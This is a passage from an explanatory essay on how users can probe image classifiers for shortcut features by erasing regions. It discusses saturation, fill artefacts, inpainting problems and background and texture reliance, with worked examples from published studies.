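The physicians knew about hearts, but they too lacked knowledge of how training data shape a model. Five participants made edits whose results they could not explain, typically because they expected the classifier's answer to move towards one of the abnormal types and it moved towards normal instead. The classifier had learned from data in which 89.3% of the beats were normal and only 2.7% belonged to one of the abnormal types, so it was poor at recognising the rarer ones. None of the participants thought of this during the sessions, but they understood it when the researchers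 explained it afterwards. A lay user looking for a watermark shortcut needs this knowledge of training data.

The study offers only suggestive evidence on the fifth prediction. The physician whose stretched beat turned out normal became more confident in the model's original answer, "just because that's exactly what my thought was", and some participants said the editor had helped them understand how the model worked. But the editor made almost no difference to how often participants accepted the model's mistakes. They agreed with 73% of its wrong answers when they had the highlighted trace, 48% when they could see similar beats from the training data, and 50% when they had both the similar beats and the editor. However, agreement with wrong answers is a crude measure of understanding, each participant saw only four wrong answers per display, and the display with the editor always came last.

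### What the theory leaves out

The theory doesn't predict hit rates or false-alarm rates, so it could fit users who found 80% of shortcuts or only 10%.

It also explains little about where hypotheses come from. Hornbæk and Oulasvirta make this complaint about theories of interaction generally in *What Is Interaction?* (2017), which compares seven of them. They write that most treat people's intentions as settled before the interaction begins, and that even Norman's gulfs "say nothing about how they change via interaction". This is slightly unfair to Norman, who notes that evaluating an outcome often leads to new goals, and that people sometimes respond to events instead of starting from a plan. But he does not explain which new goal a person will form. This is a large gap for someone probing a classifier, because a surprising score is useful mainly for suggesting the next question.

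Researchers who study generative AI have found the same gap. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), on people who create 3D scenes by describing them, finds that the gulfs of execution and evaluation do not fully capture how users reason about a system's behaviour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposed third gulf, the "gulf of envisioning", between what a person intends and the prompt they write. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) adds a "gulf of abstraction" between the user's mental model and how the system represents information. The envisioning gulf resembles the fourth prediction, because a prober also has to turn a vague suspicion into a specific request. The resemblance is limited because a prompt can fail by leaving out detail, while a mask over the horse's ears is a clear request about the wrong region.

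The third omission is that the theory does not cover quantities that must be inferred from many inputs. Hutchins and colleagues assume that a better display could show the state the user wants to read, as the second Steamer display did for the rate of filling. A water tank has a definite rate at each moment, and two readings are enough to estimate it. No single run of a classifier gives the designer a measure of the model's reliance on watermarks. Someone has to infer it from many inputs, and the result depends on which inputs they choose. In the invented example, the correct average fall for pictures with a watermark was 0.30. If only one horse picture in five has a watermark, and the falls in the example are typical, the correct average over all horse pictures is 0.06, because there is nothing to erase in the other four.

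The theory can still be applied to reliance. *GUIDE* (2026) applies the gulf of evaluation to a similar case, in which designers want to know what a model that generates user interfaces will tend to produce. The tool generates interfaces repeatedly so that the designer can see a range of outputs instead of one, which the paper counts as narrowing the gulf. A classifier's user could likewise see a range of pictures. But somebody still has to choose the pictures and define the cue, and the 1985 account doesn't explain how to do either.

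### Is the framework too flexible to predict anything?

The hopeful and the gloomy reading both come from the same paper. A defender of the theory could attribute lay users' success in finding shortcuts to the short distances of painting and their failure to the long distance to the average, so neither result would support the theory.

Hornbæk and Oulasvirta raise this worry more generally. They say that Norman's seven-stage model appears in most textbooks on the subject but has limited empirical support, and that they cannot think of a single empirical challenge to it. (The cockpit experiment did test the related ideas of distance and engagement, with mixed results.) Their example of a stronger theory is Fitts's law, which predicts the average time people take to point at a target from its width and distance. Designers can use the law to calculate what a change will do, but only within a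 very narrow range. Direct manipulation applies much more broadly, but in Hornbæk and Oulasvirta's view it only makes designers aware of possibilities, without determining what will happen.

*Counterfactual Thinking* (2022) argues that theories help designers by supporting claims of the form "if the design were like this, the interaction would be like that". The account of the gulfs supports such claims when two displays serve the same goal. Norman holds that design involves tradeoffs and has no single best answer, but that some designs are clearly worse than others on every dimension.

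Three displays illustrate the ranking: Yun's, the side-by-side layout of Cabrera and colleagues, and a hypothetical screen that shows only the average fall, $R$, for a chosen cue.

| Display | To learn what an edit did to this picture, the user must | To learn how far the model relies on the cue, the user must |
|---|---|---|
| Current top label and score | Remember the earlier score and subtract, if the label is unchanged | Repeat this for many pictures and average |
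| Top five scores before and after | Subtract two visible numbers | Repeat this for many pictures and average |
| Average fall over many pictures | Look elsewhere, because the answer is missing | Read one number |

For questions about a single picture, the second display should work best and the third worst. For questions about the model, the third should work best, and the first two should be close together. Researchers can record these predictions before testing any users. If users of the side-by-side display described the model as accurately as users of the average, that would count against the theory, assuming that extra mental work leads to errors.

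The ranking does not order two designs when one is more direct on the input side and the other on the output side. It also does not show whether lay users find shortcuts reliably, since one display would rank above another whether their hit rates were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

Some of the five predictions would also come true for reasons unrelated to the gulfs. Even without a theory of interfaces, we would expect sloppy masks to give messy results and people who have never heard of shortcuts to look in the wrong places. Even the second prediction would hold partly because one photograph is weak evidence about a thousand others. To separate the effect of the display from the effect of limited evidence, an experimenter could give two groups the same complete set of before-and-after scores for 50 pictures and show the average to only one group. Both groups would have the same evidence, so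 if the group shown the average described the model more accurately, the difference would have to come from the display.

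## What does a changed score after an erasure show about the model?

The score after an erasure depends on the region the user erased, what the software fills it with, and what else in the picture supports the label. The last two are hard to see on the screen, so a user can reach a false conclusion about the model even if the tool does all the arithmetic and they read every number correctly.

### The sliding grey square

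Researchers erased image regions long before anyone built the painting tools. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier recognises the object in a photograph or infers it from the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture, recorded the classifier's confidence score for the correct label at each position, and mapped where covering the picture lowered the score.

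In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the score for "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the score was most sensitive to the wheel, although the most active feature detector in a late layer of the network responded to the lettering on the car.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model was locating the objects. The drops show that the score depended on the object, but they are weaker evidence that the surroundings did not matter, because a small square hides only a little of the background at a time and the rest can still support the label. The result also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

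Each of these measurements is a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta(S, c) = f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow c})$$

As before, $f(x)$ is the confidence score for the chosen label, and $x_{S \leftarrow c}$ is the picture $x$ with region $S$ replaced by some fill $c$, such as grey. A probe gives the change in score, $\Delta$, for one region, one fill and one picture. We first assume a perfect fill, so that erasing a cue only removes it, because this makes it easiest to see what can go wrong.

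### Two cues, three classifiers

Imagine a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a cow. Let $o$ be 1 if the cow is visible and 0 if it is not, and let $b$ be 1 or 0 in the same way for the grass behind it. The confidence score for "cow" is the logistic function of $z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is softmax for two labels, and $z$ is the raw score for "cow" minus the raw score for "no cow". The table shows three ways a classifier could combine the cues.

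| How the cues combine | $z$ | Cow and grass | Grass erased | Cow erased | Both erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue suffices | $-2 + 6\max(o,b)$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| The cues add | $-2 + 3o + 3b$ | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Both cues are needed | $-2 + 6ob$ | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three classifiers use the grass, and all three give the same score for the whole photograph. But when a user erases the grass, the score stays at 0.98 for one classifier and falls to 0.73 and 0.12 for the other two.

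The unchanged score is the most misleading because this classifier gives an empty meadow a score of 0.98 for "cow", yet the user would naturally conclude that it ignores grass. The user could discover the meadow's score by erasing the cow and leaving the grass. Erasing a cue tests whether the label depends on it, given the rest of the picture, while erasing everything else tests whether the cue is enough by itself. A search for shortcuts needs both tests. Users who follow Yun's instructions start by covering whatever they think is unimportant, so they learn whether the object is enough but not whether the background is.

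The table also shows why the fall in the score after erasing a region is not that region's share of the confidence. If both cues are needed, erasing either one lowers the score by 0.86, and the two falls add up to 1.73, which is more than the whole score. If either cue suffices, the two falls add up to zero. Even when the cues add within $z$, erasing either one alone lowers the score by 0.25, while erasing both lowers it by 0.86.

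Testing every combination would show how the cues interact, but the number of combinations doubles with each region. Two regions have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and a seven-by-seven grid has about 563 trillion.

### Redundancy in real classifiers

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) searched for such combinations by computer. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and looked for the smallest sets of squares that preserved at least 90% of the original confidence score when the rest of the photograph was blurred. For ResNet-50, the network in Yun's prototype, they found 6.76 such sets per photograph on average, each with about seven squares. These sets can overlap, and the search did not try every combination.

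ResNet-50 can therefore often reach the same label from any one of several sets of squares. A user who erases part of one set may see little change in the score because another set is still intact. This resembles the case in which either cue is enough, except that each cue is a set of squares.

Jiang and colleagues then removed squares from the sets one at a time. They found about 297 smaller combinations per photograph that still kept half of the original score for ResNet-50, and about 7,268 for Swin-T, a transformer (a newer design that treats the picture as a collection of patches). Removing a square tended to lower Swin-T's confidence only a little, which is more like the case where the cues add. The same erasure can therefore mean different things for two classifiers of similar accuracy. Jiang and colleagues caution that these are averages, and that any of their networks may use either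 strategy on a particular photograph. Their counts also depend on the blurred fill, which can itself contain some evidence for the label.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows how redundancy can arise inside a network, using an example with two inputs, both set to 1. The network's output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1, so setting either input to 0 leaves it unchanged. A method that removes one input at a time would rate both as unimportant, although they are the network's only inputs.

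### Scores near 1 and rival labels

Even when the cues simply add, softmax can make a change in $z$ barely visible in the confidence score. If $z$ falls from 8 to 5, the score drops from 0.9997 to 0.9933, less than one percentage point. If $z$ falls by the same amount from 1 to −2, the score drops from 0.73 to 0.12. The flattening of scores near 1 is called saturation.

It makes the order of edits matter. Suppose a picture has three equally important cues, each adding 3 to $z$, and $z$ is 8 when all are visible. A user erases the cues one after another.

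| Cues erased | $z$ | Confidence score | Fall since the last edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 | |
| One | 5 | 0.9933 | 0.006 |
| Two | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Three | −1 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The last cue erased appears about a hundred times as important as the first, although they contribute equally. A user would dismiss the watermark if they erased it first, but blame it for nearly all of the score if they erased it last. A tool could avoid this distortion by displaying $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which recovers $z$ and falls by 3 at every step. A score rounded to a whole percentage is too imprecise for this conversion, because 99% corresponds to any $z$ from about 4.2 to 5.3.

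With more than two labels, erasing a region can also raise a label's score by removing evidence for a competing label. In *Grad-CAM*, covering some regions of a picture of a cat and a dog raised the score for "tiger cat". The paper suggests that these regions may contain evidence for competing labels. A higher score therefore does not mean that the erased region was irrelevant or that the remaining parts have become better evidence.

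### What the software puts in the hole

No real fill is perfect, because no pixel value means "nothing here". A classifier processes black, grey and blurred areas like any other image content.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested how well different fills remove an object. They used software to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then filled the outline in four ways. The classifier Inception-v3 had labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

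| What replaced the bird | Photographs still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen point out that a bird's shape is still visible after blurring or greying. A user who covered a bird exactly with grey paint would leave a grey bird shape, and might think the model used the background when it had used the outline. The background may also have contributed, since some birds usually appear in the same surroundings. The accuracy figures do not separate the effect of the outline from that of the background.

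Random noise gave the lowest accuracy even though it left the outline visible too. A low score therefore doesn't prove a clean removal, because a strange fill can also disrupt how the classifier processes the rest of the picture. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a network's confidence score for a freight car fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey patch hid part of the car. The score fell to 0.003 when grey covered pieces of the background and left the car in view. Anyone who took these drops at face value would conclude that the background mattered more than the car.

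Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. They blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how ResNet-50's labels changed. When they removed a random half of each picture, the labels shifted towards a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed labels had little to do with the originals. ResNet-50 also switched labels quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. It mislabelled a photograph of a flatworm whether they removed the most relevant patches, the least relevant ones or a random selection.

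These labels make some sense, because a photograph with many black squares looks like a crossword. But the classifier is then responding to the user's mask as well as to what remains of the photograph.

Missingness bias matters for one of Yun's suggested uses, in which a patient covers a suspected tumour and sees whether the diagnosis changes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". Predictions for masked scans generally shifted towards "healthy", even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. A patient who covered the tumour and saw "healthy" would seem to have proof that the classifier had been using it, but covering something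 else might have had the same effect.

A sensible control is to cover an area of the same size and shape elsewhere and compare the two drops in score. Agarwal and Nguyen's measurements suggest how much the control alone might change the score. Across 1,000 photographs, a grey square 53 pixels wide changed the score by 0.09 on average when it lay outside the box around the object. An inpainted square in the same places changed it by 0.04. The extra 0.05 may come from a grey patch being unusual in a photograph, but it may also be a real effect of the background that inpainting did not reveal because it replaced grass with more grass.

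### Leaving patches out, or correcting the score

Jain and colleagues found a way to avoid the fill. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small filters across the whole picture, so every position must contain something. A vision transformer processes a set of patches, so some can be dropped instead of painted over. With patches dropped, the transformer usually kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were gone. When the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise reports masked pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified but transformers labelled correctly.

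The benefit comes from dropping the patches, so a transformer that receives black patches is still at risk. Sridhar and colleagues' tumour classifier was a vision transformer. Dropping patches is also less precise than using a brush, because the software has to drop whole patches.

Another approach is to train the classifier on pictures with missing patches, so that erased images resemble its training data. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the problem for ResNet-50. However, the user would then be probing a retrained model, which may not have the same shortcuts as the original.

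Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its raw scores with a formula, $z' = Wz + b$. They fit the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ on pairs of intact and masked pictures, so that the adjusted label for a masked picture matches the classifier's label for the intact one. The adjustment reduced the overall drift towards particular labels, often by more than retraining did. However, fitting the formula to preserve labels could make it risky in a search for shortcuts. If many of the training masks happened to cover a shortcut, the formula might also remove part of the genuine fall in score that the user was looking for. Sridhar and colleagues did not test it for this purpose.

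### Can inpainting solve the problem?

Inpainting, which seems like the natural remedy, can fill an erased region with plausible content that is also evidence for the label. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a user erases the snow, the inpainter fills the region with more snow, based on the rest of the scene. If the user erases the animal, the inpainter fills that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on. In both cases the score may hold steady or rise even though the classifier depends on snow.

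Inpainting the background also tends to add parts of the object that the user kept, because an inpainter works from whatever remains in the picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the birds in 50 photographs and inpainted everything around them, the new backgrounds contained stray feathers and beaks.

Picard and colleagues argue that a fill should remove information about the label while leaving a picture that still resembles those the classifier learned from. None of the 11 standard fills they tested did both well, and those that removed more information also produced stranger pictures. For most of the fills, the classifier still gave a confident label to a picture made up entirely of the fill. They propose generating a fill for each model by searching for an image that leaves the model's second-to-last layer at zero. These generated fills balanced the two requirements better than the standard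 ones did. They also differed greatly between models, so there may be no single fill that works as a blank for every model.

Better inpainting software has created a new problem, because it can restore an object the user meant to erase if the mask misses part of its edge. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried to remove three rose hips from a photograph with the program LaMa. The mask followed the rose hips closely but missed slivers of their edges, and LaMa painted the fruit back in from these slivers. Widening the mask by eight pixels removed the fruit, and the confidence score dropped sharply. So a user who traces an object closely may get a worse result than one who paints generously around it, although a wider mask may also hide a neighbouring cue. This complicates the prediction that more precise masks lead to more accurate conclusions.

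Plain colours are no safer in general. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills, including black and various average colours, on a photograph of a sticking plaster. None of these fills produced an explanation that ranked the plaster as the most important region, but LaMa with a widened mask did. They also measured how far large sets of masked pictures differed from real ones, with lower scores meaning more natural pictures. LaMa scored 6.7, plain average colours scored 30.5, and DeepFill, the older inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen had used, scored 56.5. Inpainting can therefore be less natural than a flat colour, at least with masks made of many scattered pieces, as in this test.

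In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show that deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels can change a classifier's label while most of the picture remains visible. They use an image generator to repaint the supposedly important region as the classifier's second choice, rather than looking for a neutral fill. If the top label switches to that second choice, they count this as evidence that the region mattered. This guards against meaningless switches to "jigsaw puzzle". But the generator adds evidence for the new label as well as removing evidence for the old one, so a switch does not show what removal alone would have done. They repaint at most half of the picture because beyond that the generator often switches the label just by adding another object.

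Repeating an edit with a different inpainter helps check whether the result depends on the inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from pictures to compare what people and 19 vision-language models mention when they describe a scene. It then repeated everything with a second inpainter of a very different design, and the gap between people and models remained. This makes it less likely that one inpainter caused the result, although two inpainters can share a tendency, such as filling erased snow with more snow.

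### Changes outside the mask

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows that inpainting with latent diffusion, a common method in current image editors, also changes the picture outside the selected region, though a user would reasonably assume otherwise. The editor compresses the whole picture into a smaller code, edits the code and rebuilds the whole picture from it. The rebuilt background looks almost the same but has lost some fine detail. Compressing and rebuilding caused 97% of the background change that the researchers measured.

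Nebioglu and colleagues studied programs that detect AI-edited pictures and found a large effect. One detector flagged 91% of genuine photographs as fake after they had only been compressed and rebuilt. When the researchers pasted the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, the detector's accuracy on edited pictures fell from 94% to 55%, close to guessing. It had relied mostly on the altered background rather than the painted region.

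They did not test ordinary object classifiers, many of which may ignore such faint changes. The risk is greatest for a classifier whose shortcut is a faint trace, such as the camera or file-compression marks that Stojnić and colleagues describe. Inpainting one corner could disturb that trace across the whole picture, and the user would attribute the changed score to whatever had been in the corner. Pasting the original pixels back outside the erased region prevents this, as does using an inpainter that works directly on pixels.

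### Yun's five photographs

Yun began each demonstration by painting over everything except what seemed most representative of the label.

| Photograph | Visible after the first edit | Top label and score | Visible after the second edit | Top label and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | The dog | Golden retriever, 0.49 | The dog's face | Labrador retriever, 0.83 |
| Soccer ball | The ball | Soccer ball, 0.94 | The ball and the leg touching it | Soccer ball, 0.86 |
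| Coffee mug | The mug | Coffee mug, 0.74 | The mug without its handle | Pill bottle, 0.44 |
| Bakery | Shelves | Tobacco shop, 0.08 | Shelves, a person and some of the interior | Bakery, 0.46 |
| Cinema | Screen and stage | Spotlight, 0.14 | Screen, stage and some seats | Cinema, 0.32 |

Yun concludes that the retriever's body and background can both influence the result. This is mostly justified, because the score fell when paint hid the background and the label changed when paint hid the body. But the paint itself may have caused part of the fall in score, since Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 predicts poorly when large areas are masked. The 0.83 score is for a different breed, perhaps because the network needed the coat or the body to tell the two breeds apart.

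Yun concludes that the soccer ball is the most critical feature. The score of 0.94 is good evidence that the ball was enough by itself, and that heavy masking does not always ruin ResNet-50's answer. But "most critical" is a stronger claim because it compares the ball with everything else, and Yun never hid the ball while leaving the surroundings visible. If the player and the pitch had also scored 0.94 without the ball, either cue would have been enough.

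The mug's score rose to 0.74 when paint covered the background, possibly because the background had supported a rival label. When paint hid the handle too, "pill bottle" became the top label at 0.44, so "coffee mug" scored at most 0.44, a fall of at least 0.30. Yun is right that the handle affected the answer in that edit. But the background was already covered, and the network might have kept the label "coffee mug" without a handle if the table or kitchen had still been visible. The paint also left a plain cylinder, which is the outline of a pill bottle. Relying on the handle would not be a shortcut anyway, because a handle is a sensible cue for a mug.

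The bakery and cinema edits support less than Yun claims. In both cases the correct label returned when Yun uncovered more of the picture, and Yun credits the shop's surroundings and the cinema's seats. But uncovering the seats also reduced the amount of paint, which could itself have brought the label back. Yun could have tested this by uncovering an equal area of wall or ceiling while leaving the seats hidden. The bakery edit also revealed a person and parts of the interior together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

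### Cabrera and colleagues' docks and ballplayers

Cabrera and colleagues filled the erased regions by inpainting, which avoids leaving blocks of paint. They used Telea and PatchMatch, older algorithms that do not rebuild the whole picture as latent diffusion does. In one example, a user replaced the boats' masts with sky, and the model's label changed to "ocean liner". Cabrera and colleagues call the new label wrong because the edit does not change what the picture shows. This conclusion follows, since the dock is still there.

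One erasure is not enough to conclude that the classifier recognises docks by their masts. The top label can flip after a tiny change in scores if two labels were nearly tied, so the size of the change matters more than the flip. Users can check that size in the tool's side-by-side scores. They could also inpaint a similar strip of empty sky, which should leave the scores almost unchanged. If the "dock" score fell as much as it did when the masts were erased, the inpainting itself would be the likely cause.

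Cabrera and colleagues give an example of resilience in which the user removed the ball, glove and base from a photograph of a baseball player. The top two labels had been "baseball" and "ballplayer", and the classifier still recognised a baseball player after the edit, though its scores changed. They find this surprising because a person would consider those objects important. The result shows that the classifier could label this photograph without the objects, but not that it ignores them, because the player's clothes, posture and surroundings may have been enough. The inpainter also replaced the objects with brown dirt. If dirt is a cue for baseball, the edit removed some evidence for the label and added other evidence, as when an inpainter replaces a husky with snow.

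Cabrera and colleagues also mention a picture of a water bottle that the classifier relabelled as a concert after the user removed a person. This suggests a shortcut more strongly than the other demonstrations do, because the presence of a person shouldn't affect the label "water bottle". To confirm that the classifier relies on people, a user would need to see the "water bottle" score fall when they removed people from other photographs of bottles, and fall less when they removed something else of the same size.

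## Which shortcuts can be erased, and which cannot?

A brush selects pixels, so it can isolate a cue only if the cue occupies its own pixels. A user can cover the watermark on a horse photograph without touching the horse, but cannot erase the texture of the horse's coat without also erasing its colour and the lines of its body. The trace left by a particular camera covers the whole picture, so a brush cannot isolate it either. Even a tool that filled erased regions perfectly would therefore expose only some shortcuts.

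### Marks with a place of their own

The source tag got onto the horse photographs by accident. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had collected the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Nobody noticed the tag when the collection became a standard test, and the test results did not reveal it. Lapuschkin and colleagues report their two classifiers' average precision, which measures how well each one ranks pictures of an object above other pictures. For horses, it was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the deep network, although only the Fisher vector model used the tag.

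The tag is the easiest shortcut to test with a brush. It sits at the bottom of the picture, usually on the left. A user who covers it should see the evidence for "horse" weaken, and see much less change after covering an equal patch of grass. But they would not learn whether the tag's position matters. The Fisher vector model describes eight areas of the picture separately (the whole, three parts and four quarters), so a tag that always appears in the same corner gets its own set of numbers. The same tag at the top right might have little effect, but an erasing tool can't move it there.

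A hospital's tag on an X-ray is the same kind of shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues stamped the letters "MGH" on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to sort X-rays by age group. The letters have no medical connection with age. Covering them should lower the score for the youngest group, and black paint works well if the letters are on a black margin. Because the researchers planted the tag, they could be sure what the model had learned, but the experiment doesn't show how often real hospital tags become shortcuts.

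Software can also search for such marks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* drops each of a picture's 196 patches in turn and records the fall $\delta_k$ in the confidence score for the correct label. It then compares the largest fall outside the box around the object with the largest fall inside:

$$M = \frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}} \delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}} \delta_k}$$

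A value above 1 suggests that the model relies more on something outside the object. The paper lists watermarks and background artefacts among the common sources of this reliance in ImageNet. The measure would not detect reliance on a watermark printed across the object, because the watermark would be inside the box.

The deep network that did not rely on the horse tag had a different shortcut, one that users could not have isolated by painting. The network needed square pictures, so software padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around aeroplanes this produced bands of plain blue, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. Someone painting on the original photograph would never see the bands. If they painted over the sky at the edge, the software would repeat the paint into the padding, and they would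 attribute the result to the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 labels, and found it only after a computer had sorted the maps into groups.

### Removing a cue and adding it

Covering the tag on a horse photograph tests whether the classifier still recognises the horse without it. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car tests whether the tag can make the classifier answer "horse". The two tests can disagree even when the tag contributes the same amount in both photographs.

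Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tag always adds 3 to $z$, the raw score for "horse" minus the raw score for "no horse".

| Photograph | $z$ without tag | Score without tag | $z$ with tag | Score with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a horse | 6 | 0.998 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| Car | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |

Saturation hides the tag's contribution in the horse photograph, so erasing the tag lowers the score by only about 0.002, a drop that a user would reasonably ignore. If the user pastes the tag onto the car, the model classifies the car as a horse.

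Erasing can also reveal a shortcut that pasting misses, so a thorough search needs both edits. If a classifier outputs "horse" only when the image contains both a horse-like body and a tag, erasing the tag from a horse photo changes the label, but pasting the tag onto a car does not. The reliance score that Adebayo and colleagues use counts how often an added cue switches the label, so it would be low for this classifier.

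With an erase-only tool, the nearest substitute for pasting is to cover everything except the tag. If "horse" keeps a high score, the tag alone is enough to produce that label. A low score is hard to interpret, because that much paint can change the label too.

### Backgrounds

A background occupies different pixels from the object, so a patient user can trace around the object and cover either one. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did both by computer, using photographs from nine broad classes such as dog, insect and fish, and also placed cut-out objects on other backgrounds. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on these classes. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

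| What the network received | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Background with the object blacked out along its outline | 55.8% |
| Background with the box around the object filled with copied background | 43.6% |
| Background with the box around the object blacked out | 34.0% |

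With the background erased, the network was still right 84.1% of the time. A user who tried this on a few photographs would probably conclude that the network hardly needed the background. But erasing the object instead exposes the shortcut, because the same network was still right between 34.0% and 55.8% of the time using only the background.

The spread in the second test comes partly from information about the object that remained after erasing. Blacking out the object along its outline preserves its shape. A black box hides the shape but reveals the object's size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues checked this with a network trained only on objects against black, which could not have learned anything about scenery. It labelled about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, twice the rate of guessing.

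Neither erasure shows what happens when the background points to the wrong answer. To test this, the researchers compared objects on new backgrounds from their own class with objects on backgrounds from a random class. Both kinds of picture have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the 14.3-percentage-point difference in accuracy comes from the backgrounds. A user with a brush can black out a background to remove its help, but can't swap in one that misleads the model.

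Two of the paper's figures are easy to misread. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class. They were searching for the worst background for each object, so ordinary backgrounds mislead far less often. They also estimate that one classifier needed the background for 35% of the photographs, because it was right on the original and wrong when the object had a random background. That 35% includes objects the classifier might have recognised against a black background, which has no scenery to mislead it.

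A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, like the one in Yun's prototype, depended less on scenery. Its accuracy differed by only 6.0 points between the two kinds of swap. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer labels nor more training pictures explained much of the improvement. When a shortcut is weaker, users will find more photographs in which editing the scenery has no effect.

The colour of the paint can also matter, so Bersch and colleagues placed cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. A user could easily repeat an erasure in both black and white. If only the black version lowers the score, the paint is a more likely cause than the missing scenery.

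### Texture and colour

Covering a cat's fur also covers its ears, legs and markings. To test texture and shape separately, users could try filling the cat with black, which leaves a silhouette, or covering everything except a patch of fur, which leaves texture with almost no outline.

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes in 2018 and found that they recognised far fewer than people did. They did not take this as proof that networks rely on texture, because a network trained on photographs may fail on a silhouette simply because it looks so unlike a photograph. The patch of fur does not isolate texture, since it still contains colour and small shapes such as the edges of stripes.

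They then made cues compete instead of removing them. They built 1,280 pictures like the cat with elephant skin, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. For several years these results were the standard evidence that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

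Burgert and colleagues challenged it in 2025. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and bits of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Preferring a cue when two cues conflict also differs from needing it in an ordinary photograph. Their own test weakened one property at a time and found that ResNet-50 needed local shape more than texture. A newer training recipe reduced this dependence. The network then kept 62% of its accuracy after they scrambled the local shapes, more than twice as much as before, compared with 76% for people.

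The dispute is still open. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a large loss of accuracy may only mean that the filter did a lot of damage. They measure the damage without using a neural network, by calculating how distinct the classes remain in simple measurements of the pictures:

$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{filtered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

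Here $J$ is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when warping disrupted shape. But the experiment also used a smooth warp instead of the scrambling used by Burgert and colleagues. Even before the damage was matched, with each filter at one fixed setting, ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy after warping and 64% after blurring. The choice of filter may therefore explain part of the reversal.

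Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examine the original pictures and find many hard to recognise. In a study with 88 participants, people agreed less about the textures (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the shapes (0.73). When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet label, they named the shape correctly in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Their well-known preference for texture is therefore based on a minority of their answers.

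Researchers who can filter the whole image cannot agree on which cues ResNet-50 uses, so a user who can only paint or erase regions is unlikely to settle the question. If covering the fur lowered the score, the user could not tell whether the texture, the colour or the shape had mattered.

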